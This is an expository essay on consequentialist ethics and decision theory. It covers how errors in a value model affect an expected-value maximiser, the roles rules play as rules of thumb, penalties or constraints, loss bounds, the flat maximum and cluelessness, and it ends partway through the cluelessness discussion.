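# Maximising expected value with an imperfect value model, and what rules change

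## Expected value, decision procedures and rules

Consequentialism is a family of ethical theories that judge acts, rules or motives by how good their results are. The best known is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who took good results to mean happiness, though a consequentialist can also count knowledge, friendship or fairness as good in itself. People reason the same way outside ethics when they estimate the results of each option and pick the one with the best estimate. But an agent who misjudges the consequences may do worse than one who follows a simple rule without estimating anything. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over what a consequentialist should conclude from that.

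### Expected value and the value model

An option is one of the actions or policies an agent chooses among. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, adds that the options in a choice exclude one another and together exhaust the possibilities; his example is a person who can tell the truth, lie or say nothing. An option can lead to several outcomes, each with a probability and a worth, which is a number for how good or bad the outcome would be. The option's expected value is the sum of probability times worth over its possible outcomes.

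Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives a simple calculation. An act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of an outcome worth −3 has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Suppose the only alternative is to leave things as they are, which is certain to be worth 0. A maximiser, meaning an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated expected value, will then choose the act, even though it has a 60% chance of turning out badly.

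A good choice can have a bad result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, reasonably thinking it will help. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly, because they judge acts by their actual results. Others judge acts by the results the person could have expected. Whichever view is right, people can only use expectations when deciding what to do.

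An option's expected value depends on whose probabilities are used. They could come from the agent's own beliefs, from the beliefs current around her, or from the evidence available at the time, even if nobody had noticed it. Hooker lists all three without settling on one. Pettit holds agents to what they could rationally expect and to what is in fact good, so a careless belief about either is no defence. An estimate can be mistaken only if there is some outside standard of this kind. The true value of an option is how good its results are in expectation, by the standard the agent means to serve. The value model, which might be a spreadsheet or just a hunch, is whatever the agent uses to estimate true value by predicting outcomes and giving each a probability and a worth.

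The two can easily differ. Suppose the evidence in the example above supports a 35% chance of the good outcome, but the agent's value model uses 40%. The true value of the act is 0.35 × 5 − 0.65 × 3 = −0.2. The maximiser calculates +0.2, so she acts and ends up 0.2 worse off in expectation than if she had done nothing. This shortfall is her loss, defined as the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the option chosen. An error of five percentage points was enough to reverse the choice because the two options were close in value.

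People can be wrong about more than probabilities. Hooker points out that they often do not know all their options, what an option might lead to, or how much a result would be worth. Finding out also takes time. He imagines someone who spends months deciding between two cheap bicycles and meanwhile loses an extra forty-five minutes every working day by walking. The lost time is worth more than the difference in value between the bicycles.

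### Act consequentialism and the charge of self-defeat

Act consequentialism, in its usual form, is the view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have better results. Its defenders disagree about what makes results good and about whether actual or expected results count. The definition does not include a method for deciding what to do.

Critics have nonetheless read it as an instruction to calculate. F. H. Bradley complained in 1876 that utilitarianism would have people work out the common good before every decision. Later writers developed this complaint into the argument that the theory is self-defeating, because someone who tries to apply it will bring about worse results, by its own measure, than someone who applies a different theory. *Act-utilitarianism* (Bales 1971), which did most to shape the reply, sets out several versions of this argument.

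The simplest objection to calculating before every act is that it takes time. A person who stops to weigh up whether to rescue a drowning man has, in effect, chosen not to. A more theoretical version is that the requirement could lead to a regress. An agent choosing between A and B can also calculate which to do, and calculating is a third act, C. If every act needs a calculation, she must now calculate whether to do A, B or C, and that is a fourth act, D, which needs a calculation as well. Bales also discusses Richard Brandt's case of a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked people to save fuel and keep their rooms at 50°F. He reasons that most of the English will comply, that a few warm rooms will not affect the war, and that he would be much happier at 70°F. So he turns up the heating, but if everybody reasoned like him, the country would lose the war.

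Hooker adds that people would trust each other less if they knew that others would lie, steal or break promises whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best. People know that self-interest distorts such calculations, so they would put a great deal of effort into protecting themselves and very little into cooperating.

Bales does not dispute that calculating is often hopeless, but he answers that these arguments count against a decision procedure, the method an agent uses to decide. Act utilitarianism can instead be a criterion of rightness, the standard by which an act counts as right whether or not anyone uses it to decide. The right acts may well be the ones with the best consequences even if comparing consequences is a poor way to find them. Bales does not claim to have shown that act utilitarianism is true, and he concedes that some of its defenders, including J. J. C. Smart,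 did offer it as a method for making decisions.

Henry Sidgwick had already written that the end which supplies the standard need not be the end people consciously aim at. John Austin, in the nineteenth century, denied that any sound utilitarian thought "the lover should kiss his mistress with an eye to a common weal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where total return is what makes an investment good, but the best strategy may be to buy an index fund and stop trying to pick winners.

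Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, addressed a more personal form of the charge, that living by such a theory estranges people from their friends, projects and feelings. Railton argued that consequentialist theories, properly understood, need not defeat themselves in this way. His model is the "sophisticated consequentialist". *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes this person as committed to an objectively consequentialist life without much concern to think like a consequentialist.

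The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) illustrates an extreme form of this separation with a hypothetical gas that would turn everyone into a reliable deontologist, someone who holds that duties such as keeping promises are binding in themselves. If the converts would do more good than before, consequentialists ought to release the gas and stop being consequentialists. Some critics object that a theory that cannot guide action is not a moral theory. Consequentialists reply that this objection confuses whether a theory is true with whether people should believe it. Fullhart, in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, goes further and denies that self-defeat is sufficient grounds for rejecting a theory.

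The reply does seem to save the criterion, but it gives the agent little guidance beyond deciding in whichever way leads to the best results. Ord (2005) remarks in *Consequentialism and decision procedures* that most texts mention this reply only briefly, although it might mean that a consequentialist should give up calculating altogether.

### Which procedure does best

Whether it does mean that depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how much value is lost through them. Hooker compares two procedures, each of which leads to 1,000 acts. One yields 990 acts that are the best available and 10 disasters, each with a loss of *D*. The other never yields the best act, but each of its acts falls short by only a small amount, *d*. The total losses are 10*D* and 1,000*d*, so the first procedure is worse whenever *D* is more than 100 times *d*, even though it picks the best act 99% of the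 time.

Hooker thinks it is clear that people should not make everyday moral decisions by calculating case by case. He argues that ignorance, the time and effort of calculating, bias and the need for trust would each be enough to rule it out, and he reports that virtually all consequentialists favour a procedure made up mostly of familiar rules against violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking. But this conclusion is about people, who are hurried and biased and have to live with one another. Sidgwick was prepared to consider that an elite who calculated better than the rest might use the utilitarian method in private. The suggestion is logical even if one dislikes it, because the best procedure for an agent depends on how accurate the agent's value model is.

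*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* argues that consequentialists cannot straightforwardly adopt the habits of people who are not consequentialists. One worry is that a person who keeps promises only because doing so generally has good consequences has a reason to calculate the consequences again whenever a promise becomes hard to keep.

### Three roles for a rule

The rule "Do not lie" can enter a decision procedure in three different ways, which an example from Hooker illustrates. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, nobody saw you, and you are nearly certain that the truth will annoy her and strain your relationship.

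He gives no figures, so these are invented. Telling the truth is worth −2. Saying nothing is worth −3, because she will take silence for an admission and also resent it. A lie has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, worth 0, and a 5% chance of being discovered, worth −20, so its expected value is −1. By these estimates, lying maximises expected value.

A *rule of thumb* saves time. Smart, whom Bales quotes, thought of moral rules as rough guides for occasions when there is no time to think or when the drawbacks of thinking would outweigh the benefits. On this view, you tell the truth out of habit if you have two seconds to answer, but you set the rule aside and lie if you have ten minutes and the figures above. Critics reply that you still have to decide when to set the rule aside, which restarts the regress.

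A rule can also be a *penalty*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consequentialists who hold that false belief is bad in itself, so that deceiving someone counts against an act even when it hurts nobody. If lying carries a penalty of 3 points, the lie falls from −1 to −4, below the truth at −2. You tell the truth, but only because the lie's advantage was smaller than the penalty.

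A *constraint* removes options, whatever their estimated value, before the agent compares the rest. If a constraint rules out lying, for example, the agent chooses between telling the truth and staying silent.

So far, the penalty and the constraint lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices if telling the truth would also expose a colleague, who would lose her job. Telling the truth is then worth −12 and silence −5 (the boss suspects something but cannot prove it), while lying stays at −1.

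| How you treat the rule | Truth −2, silence −3, lie −1 | Truth −12, silence −5, lie −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, with time to calculate | Lie | Lie |
| Cost of 3 for lying | Tell the truth | Lie |
| Constraint against lying | Tell the truth | Say nothing |

The last row shows that an agent under a constraint can go on maximising. She does it over a shorter list.

Even a very large penalty for lying differs from a constraint on your own lying, because the penalty can favour telling one lie to prevent several by other people, which the constraint forbids. Suppose one lie of yours would prevent five equally serious lies by others. If every lie counts as 3 points of harm, whoever tells it, your lie causes 3 points of harm and prevents 15. Making each lie count a thousand times more only strengthens the case for lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about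 rights: a theory that ranks rights violations as worse than any other harm still permits some violations in order to prevent others.

The roles also differ in how much they rely on the value model. Lying beats telling the truth in the original case only while the chance of discovery is below 10%, and Hooker warns that people tend to underestimate how much acts that benefit themselves harm others. An agent under a constraint doesn't need to estimate the chance of discovery, so a wrong estimate can't mislead her, but she forgoes whatever good an occasional lie would have done. Hooker's rule against lying is a constraint with an exception, since he adds an overriding rule to prevent disasters, but a slightly better result is not enough to trigger that exception.

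### Rule consequentialism

An act consequentialist can use rules in any of these roles, because all three belong to the decision procedure. An awkward result is that you can follow the recommended procedure and still act wrongly. If you obey the constraint and tell your boss the truth, you act wrongly by the act-consequentialist criterion, because the lie had the higher expected value. Act consequentialists usually answer that whether to blame you is a separate question, which depends on the consequences of blaming you.

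Rule consequentialism makes rules part of the criterion of right and wrong. In Hooker's formulation, an act is wrong if and only if it is forbidden by the code of rules whose widespread internalisation would produce the greatest expected value. Internalising a rule means letting it shape one's motives and habits, not just memorising it, so the effort of teaching a code counts against it and the best code cannot be very long or complicated. Bales uses another of Brandt's cases, in which a boy has mown the lawn and wants his pay. On Brandt's reading, an act utilitarian should pay him only if there is no better use for the money. A rule consequentialist asks instead what would happen if people in general kept their agreements only on that condition. Agreements would soon disappear, so the boy should be paid. By the same reasoning, if the best code forbids lies of that kind, your honest answer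 to your boss was right, and not just the product of a sensible habit. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics warns against confusing this view with the distinction between criteria and procedures, which is easy to do because most act consequentialists also recommend living by rules. But they would say that when a particular lie is wrong, it is wrong because some other act would have done more good.

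## Why a maximiser needs accurate values for every option

A maximiser needs accurate values for every option because a large enough overestimate of any one of them can put it at the top of her ranking. Her loss depends only on the option she takes and the best one available, but she doesn't know beforehand which options those will be.

### How much an error can cost

Write V(x) for the true value of an option x, and M(x) for the value model's estimate of it. Let b be the best option and c the one the agent chooses. Her loss is V(b) − V(c), which splits into three parts:

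loss = [V(b) − M(b)] + [M(c) − V(c)] − [M(c) − M(b)]

When a maximiser picks the option with the highest estimated value, her loss is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the one she chose. This equals the amount by which the model undervalues the best option, plus the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one, minus the chosen option's lead over the best option in the estimates. The lead cannot be negative, because she picked the highest estimate. So if every estimate is within e of the truth, the first two amounts are each at most e, and the loss is at most 2e. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) gives essentially this proof while developing a theory of how quickly decisions improve with data.

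The loss can come very close to 2e. Suppose two options have true values of 10 and 8.1, and the model estimates them at 9 and 9.1. The agent takes the option worth 8.1 and loses 1.9, although each estimate is off by only 1. If the errors stayed at 1 but the gap between the estimates were smaller, the loss would be even closer to 2. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) gives a similar example for decisions made over several steps, so a tighter proof could not remove the factor of two.

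An agent that knows e, the largest possible error in any of its estimates, can narrow down which option is best, because the best option's estimate cannot be more than 2e below the highest estimate. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) uses this fact to shorten a search. If e is 1 and the estimates are 9.1, 9, 8 and 3, the agent can rule out the option at 3, but any of the others might be best.

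Errors in estimated values can cause larger losses when decisions are repeated. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result that Singh and Yee proved in 1994. It concerns an agent who acts repeatedly and values a reward one step away at a fraction γ of the same reward now. She judges each action partly by the estimated value of the situation it leads to. If those estimates are within e of the true values, her total loss can be as high as 2γe/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, this is 198e, because she can make the same small mistake at every step.

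Most errors do much less damage than these bounds allow. *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* (Bontempi, 2023) analyses a choice between two actions, where an error does no harm unless it reverses their ranking, in which case the agent loses the whole gap between their values. The expected loss is therefore the chance of a reversal times the gap. Suppose the error in the estimated difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the true gap is 0.1, the agent chooses wrongly 46% of the time but loses only 0.05 on average. If the gap is 3, the agent chooses wrongly about once in 740 choices and loses 0.004 on average. The average loss is largest at a gap of about 0.75, where it is still only 0.17. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) and *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) likewise observe that learning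 agents confuse options most easily when choosing the wrong one loses little.

This is reassuring if there are two options and the errors are ordinary in size. In a long list of options, at least one very large error is much more likely, even if such errors are rare.

### Average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a maximiser has 1,000 options, and her value model is exactly right about 999 of them, including the best, which is worth 40. The remaining option is worth −100, but the model estimates it at 50. The mean absolute error is 150/1,000, or 0.15, which would make the model look very accurate. Even the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, is only 4.7. But the maximiser chooses the misjudged option because it has the highest estimate, and she gets −100 instead of 40, a loss of 140.

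Someone who chose at random would pick the bad option about once in a thousand choices. If the other true values are spread evenly between 0 and 40, the random chooser can expect about 19.9, while the maximiser gets −100. Average error is a fair measure of how much errors affect a random chooser, because she is equally likely to pick any option. The maximiser picks the bad option because its estimated value is far too high.

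Nor would a spot check be likely to help. If the agent tested 50 of the options at random before relying on the model, she would have a 5% chance of including the bad one. She would do better to test whichever option came out on top, provided she can test it before acting on it. (Even without one huge error, smaller random errors tend to bring overvalued options to the top.)

The same mismatch arises in algorithm design. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) describes a method for large decision problems that fits its estimates by minimising mean squared error. But bounding the loss from the resulting choices requires computing the maximum error, which the fitting did not minimise.

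### Overvaluing and undervaluing

The direction of an error also matters a great deal. In this example, option A is worth 40, B is worth 30 and C is worth −100. Each row below has one estimate that is off by 150 points and two that are correct.

| Error in the value model | Choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A at 190 | A | 0 |
| A at −110 | B | 10 |
| B at 180 | B | 10 |
| B at −120 | A | 0 |
| C at 50 | C | 140 |
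| C at −250 | A | 0 |

Overvaluing any option other than the best can change the choice, if the error is large enough to put that option on top. Undervaluing an option changes the choice only if that option would otherwise have won. Overvaluing can also do more damage. If the model undervalues only the best option, the agent at worst picks the second best and loses the difference in value, here 10 points. If the model overvalues one option, the agent can end up with the worst on the list.

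Undervaluing several options can do more harm than undervaluing one. If the model values A at −110 and B at −120, the agent chooses C, which is correctly valued at −100, and loses 140 without having overvalued anything.

An agent can use this asymmetry by deliberately estimating low. Suppose she gives each option a floor, a minimum she is sure it is worth, and picks the option with the highest floor. Her choice is worth at least its own floor, which is at least as high as the best option's floor. Her loss is therefore at most the difference between the best option's true value and its floor, however little she knows about the other options.

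*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) develops this idea for algorithms that must learn from a fixed set of data. It shows that an algorithm that treats its estimates as accurate may need data about every available policy to guarantee a near-optimal choice, because it might overvalue any policy the data do not cover. A pessimistic algorithm can do well without such complete data, and experiments on a simple grid world and four small video games support the analysis. However, a pessimist passes over good options she knows little about. If the best option is one of these, the lower bound on its value is low, so the guarantee is weak.

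### Errors that do no harm

Wang and colleagues stress that a maximiser uses estimates only to compare options. If the model adds 1,000 points to every estimate, e is at least 1,000 and the 2e bound becomes useless, but the choice stays the same. If overvaluations count as positive errors and undervaluations as negative ones, the loss is at most the error on the chosen option minus the error on the best one. It therefore can't exceed the difference between the model's highest and lowest errors.

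A shift is harmless only if it applies to every option, including doing nothing. In the opening example, the act had a true value of −0.2 and the status quo was worth 0. A model that adds 0.4 to every active intervention but leaves the status quo at 0 would value the act at 0.2, so a maximiser would choose it. Overvaluing action in general is therefore not a common shift, although it may look like one to somebody who compares only the active options.

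Multiplying every estimate by the same positive number is also harmless, unless a rule enters as a penalty. In the example of the boss who asks whether you left early, the truth was worth −2 and the lie −1, and a penalty of 3 points for lying made you honest. If you multiply the model's figures by four but keep the penalty at 3, the truth is worth −8 and the lie −7 after the penalty, so you lie. A constraint against lying has the same effect at any scale.

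A model that distorts some outcomes' values more than others can also change the choice, even if it ranks the outcomes correctly. A guaranteed 4 is worse than an even chance of 9 or 0, which has an expected value of 4.5. If the model replaces each outcome's value with its square root, the guaranteed option scores 2 and the gamble scores 1.5, so the maximiser chooses the guaranteed 4.

### More options need a better model

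Adding options may well raise the true value of the best one, but it can also raise e, the largest error in the agent's estimates. It cannot lower either. By the 2e bound, her choice is worth at least the value of the best option minus 2e. Suppose the best of her familiar options is worth 40 and her estimates are within 2 points of the true values. Her choice is then worth at least 36. If she extends her search to less familiar options, the best of which is worth 60, but her estimates are now only within 15 points, the guaranteed minimum drops to 30.

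A longer list improves the guarantee only if the best option's value rises by more than twice the rise in e. Here the best option's value rises by 20 and e rises by 13, so the guarantee falls by 6 points. She might still do better with the longer list, since the worst case may not happen. But to get the same guarantee as before, she would need a model accurate to within 12 points on options she has less experience with.

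Planning further ahead gives an agent more options to choose from, because it brings in courses of action whose benefits come late. *POMRL* (2022), following work by Jiang and colleagues from 2015, measured how far ahead a learning agent should plan when it has 5, 10, 20 or 50 samples per task to build its model from. With more samples, the best planning horizon was longer and the loss was smaller. *HaM-World* (2026) also found that longer planning was not always better for an agent that simulates its actions in a learned model, though it attributes this to prediction errors compounding from step to step.

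### The flat maximum

The strongest objection is that many decisions are about how much of something to do, and in those decisions the options near the best are nearly as good. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) argued that when options form a continuum, or lie very close together, large departures from the best choice make little difference to expected value. They called this the flat maximum, and wrote that researchers had "rediscovered, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times" that it exists.

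It follows from the shape of a smooth curve. Let V(x) be the true value of choosing the amount x, and let x\* be the best amount. The curve is level at its top, so for amounts close to x\*

V(x) ≈ V(x\*) − ½k(x − x\*)²

where k measures how sharply the curve bends. An agent who misses the best amount by d loses about ½kd², and if she halves the miss, she quarters the loss.

The same holds for mistakes in the value model if they change gradually from one amount to the next. Suppose the model overstates the value of each additional unit by s. The agent keeps adding units until another seems to add nothing, at −k(x − x\*) + s = 0. She overshoots x\* by s/k and loses s²/(2k).

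Suppose a drug's true value at a dose of x milligrams is 100 − (x − 10)², so k is 2 and the best dose is 10. If the model overstates the value of each additional milligram by 2 points, the doctor prescribes 11 milligrams and loses 1 point out of 100. If it overstates it by 4 points, she prescribes 12 and loses 4. Even with the smaller error, a model that is correct at 10 milligrams is wrong by as much as 20 points for doses between 0 and 20 milligrams, so the 2e bound would allow a loss of 40.

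Wang and colleagues prove a bound that covers both situations. Suppose that value falls by at least g times the square of the distance from the best option, and that the model's error changes by at most s per unit of distance. The loss is then no more than 2e or s²/g, whichever is smaller. In the drug example g is 1, so the bound falls from 40 to 4. When estimates improve at the usual statistical rate, a hundred times more data makes the errors ten times smaller. The bound on the loss becomes a hundred times smaller, provided g does not come close to zero in any situation the agent faces. They verify that in models of inventory control and service allocation, the errors are smooth enough for such fast improvement.

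The flat maximum also appears in all-or-nothing choices that depend on a cutoff. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards consider a subject who says which of two objects is brighter and earns a cent for each correct answer. She says "the first" whenever her probability that it is brighter exceeds her cutoff. The best cutoff is ½. Suppose she uses ¼ instead, and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She then chooses the less likely answer only when her probability is between ¼ and ½, which happens on a quarter of the trials. These are close calls, and they cost her an average of a quarter of a cent each. Her earnings fall from 0.75 to 0.6875 cents a trial, or by about 8%.

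Whether 8% is small depends on the comparison. A subject who ignored the objects and flipped a coin would earn 0.5 cents, so the bad cutoff loses a quarter of what careful looking could add to that. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also concede that a small percentage of a very large stake is still a lot of money.

### Dawes and equal weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, used the flat maximum to explain a surprising result about prediction. A linear model predicts an outcome, such as a student's grades, by multiplying each of several measurements by a weight and adding the results. Regression finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes compared it with a much cruder method that puts all the measurements on a common scale and weights them equally. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect.

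| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | .28 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, 90 Illinois graduate students | .33 and .37 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 Oregon graduate students | .19 | .48 | .38 | .54 |

Dawes lists the grades twice because two groups of judges predicted them. Equal weights therefore beat regression in three of the four comparisons, but in only two of the three data sets. Regression won on the psychiatric data. Its weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes estimates that it needs 15 or 20 cases per measurement to beat equal weights. The psychiatric data had 78 patients per measurement, but the Illinois data had only nine students per measurement.

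Equal weights do so well because quite different weights give similar predictions. If X and Y are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a covariance of 4 and a variance of 5 each, so they correlate at 4/5, or .80, even though the weights are swapped. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) treats this insensitivity as an advantage, since it lets people pick whichever system is cheapest to build and easiest to use. The insensitivity is not a reason to optimise the weights, because if errors in them do little harm, leaving them unoptimised does little harm too.

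The method still needs the right measurements with the right signs. Someone who uses X − 2Y instead of X + 2Y makes predictions that correlate at −.60 with the correct ones. Dawes also notes that the result seems to hold only when the measurements are not negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate at −.8, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y drops from .80 to zero.

That condition is easy to break when choosing among good options. Dawes describes how Hammond and Adelman helped Denver choose a police bullet by giving equal weight to stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Only eight of the bullets were on the frontier, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good in every respect and better in one. Among options like these, one that is better in one respect is usually worse in another, so the weights matter more than they would across all the bullets.

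Dawes's figures are also hard to apply to a maximiser because a correlation describes the ranking as a whole. In the earlier example of 1,000 options, the maximiser picks one worth −100, even though the estimates correlate at .92 with the true values when the other options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 40. Dawes defends the measure by arguing that most social choices involve picking the better candidates from a set, which calls for a good ranking. A department that admits twenty students can absorb one terrible choice, but an agent who takes only the top option bears the full loss if that option is terrible.

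### When small errors stay small

The flat maximum protects an agent if value changes smoothly near the best option and the model's error changes slowly from one option to the next. A cliff, where value drops suddenly, removes this protection. Suppose the drug is toxic above 13 milligrams, where its true value drops to −500. If the doctor's model omits the toxicity and overstates the value of each milligram by 4 points, she still prescribes 12 milligrams and loses only 4 points. If it overstates each milligram by 8 points, she prescribes 14 milligrams and loses 600 points, instead of the 16 she would have lost without the cliff.

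A false peak far from the true one is just as dangerous. If the model wrongly predicts a benefit of 150 at a dose of 40 milligrams, the maximiser chooses that dose, even though doses of 9 and 11 would have been almost as good as 10. The error must change steeply somewhere on such a curve, so s is large and only the 2e bound is still useful.

Many decisions combine a choice between separate options with a choice of amount. A doctor, for example, chooses a drug and then a dose. Once she has the right drug, a slightly wrong dose usually makes little difference, as long as it is well below the toxic range. She can't assume the same about a wrong drug, because the second-best drug may be much worse than the best, and an accurate estimate for one drug may give her no information about the error in her estimate for another.

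## How errors in predicted consequences reach the choice

An option's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its worth. An error in that sum comes from a wrong probability, a wrong worth, or an outcome that the value model leaves out.

### The error in one term

Let p be the true probability of an outcome and w its true worth. Suppose the model overstates them by Δp and Δw, which are negative if it understates them. The term should be pw, but the model calculates (p + Δp)(w + Δw), so

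error = w × Δp + p × Δw + Δp × Δw

Suppose an outcome has a 20% chance of happening and is worth 50, but the model estimates a 30% chance and a value of 40. The error in expected value is 50 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. The model gets 12 instead of 10, because two fairly large mistakes mostly offset each other.

A tiny error in the probability of an extreme outcome can change the estimate a lot, because the formula multiplies that error by the outcome's worth. Suppose a disaster worth −1,000,000 has a probability of 1 in 100,000, but the model predicts 1 in 1,000,000. The disaster should add −10 to the option's expected value but adds only −1, so the option looks 9 points better than it is. Yet the probability is off by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. For an outcome worth 10, an error of ten percentage points would change the estimate by only 1.

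If the option also brings a guaranteed benefit of 5, its true value is −5 and its estimated value is 4. A maximiser whose alternative is to do nothing, with a value of 0, takes the option and loses 5 in expectation. She probably could not have detected the error from past experience. In 10,000 trials, the chance of seeing no disaster is 99% if the model is right and still 90% if the true probability of disaster is ten times higher.

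Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a model that underestimates the probability of one outcome must overestimate the probability of at least one other. The resulting error in expected value depends on how much those outcomes differ in value. Moving ten percentage points of probability between outcomes worth 40 and 42 changes the estimate by 0.2.

### From a wrong estimate to a wrong choice

With two options, an error costs the agent nothing unless it reverses their order. Let d be the true gap between them, and suppose the error in the estimated gap is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of s. If Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x, then

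chance of a wrong choice = Φ(−d/s)

expected loss = d × Φ(−d/s)

The largest average loss is therefore about 0.17s, so halving s halves it. When the average loss is at this maximum, the agent chooses wrongly 23% of the time.

s depends on how strongly the errors in the two estimates are correlated. If each error has a standard deviation of 1 and they are independent, s is 1.41. If they correlate at 0.9, perhaps because both estimates rest on the same forecast, s is only 0.45, because most of the error cancels when the estimates are compared.

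The peak of 0.17s also assumes that the errors average zero, which the underestimated disaster violates. There the true gap is 5 in favour of doing nothing. With s at 1 and no bias, the agent would choose wrongly about once in 3.5 million choices. A bias of 9 towards acting reverses the gap, so she chooses wrongly in all but about one in 30,000 and loses 5 each time. (In a longer list, picking the highest estimate introduces a bias of its own, the optimizer's curse.)

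### Wrong probabilities and wrong worths

Bontempi used the two-option formula to compare errors in probabilities with errors in worth. In one of his examples, a program either blocks a payment or lets it through. With his figures, letting a fraudulent payment through might cost 0.3 and blocking a genuine one 0.5, while the right action costs nothing. If the payment is 95% likely to be fraudulent, the expected cost is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for blocking it and 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 for letting it through, which is more than eleven times as high.

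Bontempi added errors with the same standard deviation to the probability and the costs, and found that the errors in the costs usually raised the expected loss more. In some cases they tripled it, although by his formula this requires a standard deviation of at least 0.3, which is as large as one of the costs. Simulations with 25 different probabilities and randomly drawn costs gave similar results. He concluded that machine learning researchers put too much effort into accurate prediction and too little into determining the costs of mistakes.

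But Bontempi's formula understates the damage from probability errors, because it treats two related errors as independent. Overestimating the chance of fraud makes blocking look too good and letting the payment through look too bad, and these effects add up. With costs of 0.3 and 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 in the probability produces one of 0.08 in the estimated gap, where his formula gives 0.058. After this correction, cost errors do more damage than probability errors of the same size only if one of the two states is more than about 76% likely. The simulations still support his conclusion on average, but he measures damage relative to the smallest achievable loss, which gives extra weight to cases where one state is nearly certain.

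The comparison also depends on the units. An error of 0.1 is a third of a loss of 0.3, but it would hardly matter if the losses were 30 and 50. Proportionally, neither kind of error is worse, since a 10% error in either a probability or a worth changes their product by 10%. The better argument for Bontempi's advice is that people can check a probability against what happens later. A hospital can count how many of the patients it rated at 20% went on to have heart attacks, but it can't learn from such a count how bad it is to miss one.

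### Errors that repeat

When an agent chooses repeatedly and its estimates of the value of later situations are within e of the truth, it can lose up to 2γe/(1 − γ) in total. Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. Singh and Yee proved this in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994) for an agent that knows the rewards and the chances of reaching each situation, and that always takes the action that looks best.

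The proof starts with a single choice. An error of e in the value of the next situation becomes an error of γe in the value of the action, so one choice can lose at most 2γe if she chooses perfectly afterwards. But she may make the same mistake at every later step, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. The total loss is therefore at most 2γe × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γe/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99 and e is 1, a single choice can lose up to 1.98, and the whole sequence can lose up to 198.

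The loss in a small example comes very close to this limit. A tenant pays 1.97 points a month more than she would in another flat, and she could move there for free. If life in the cheaper flat is worth 0, her present situation is also worth 0, because she can move at once. Suppose her model assigns a value of 1 to having the old flat next month and −1 to having the new one. Staying then looks worth −1.97 + 0.99 × 1 = −0.98, and moving looks worth 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, so she stays. The calculation is the same every month, so she never moves, and her discounted loss adds up to 197.

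That total is less extreme than it looks, because at the same discount factor a steady reward of one point a month adds up to 100 points. Singh and Yee interpret their result as a loss of about twice the estimation error per step. If the agent also misjudges immediate rewards by up to 1 point, the limit rises by another 200 points.

She can't measure e directly without knowing the true values, but she can recalculate the value of each situation from the rewards and the estimated values one step ahead. If no estimate changes by more than c, then e is at most c/(1 − γ), a result that Singh and Yee take from earlier work by Porteus. With γ at 0.99, if estimates change by up to a hundredth of a point, e could be as large as 1 and the loss as large as 198. The recalculation relies on the model's predictions, so it can't reveal an outcome that the model leaves out.

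A lower discount factor reduces the limit, to 18 at γ = 0.9, but it may also hide serious failures. Singh and Yee warn that in a task whose only aim is to reach a goal, never reaching it may count as a small loss. At γ = 0.8, a goal worth 100 that is 50 steps away is worth only 0.0014 at the start.

### Consequences nobody can foresee

Leaving a consequence out of the model has the same effect as estimating its contribution at zero, which is a bad estimate for a disaster that should contribute −10. But every act also has consequences that nobody could have included, and in 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that these leave consequentialists clueless.

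Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, illustrates the problem with the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, and they in turn delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a consequence of stopping to help.

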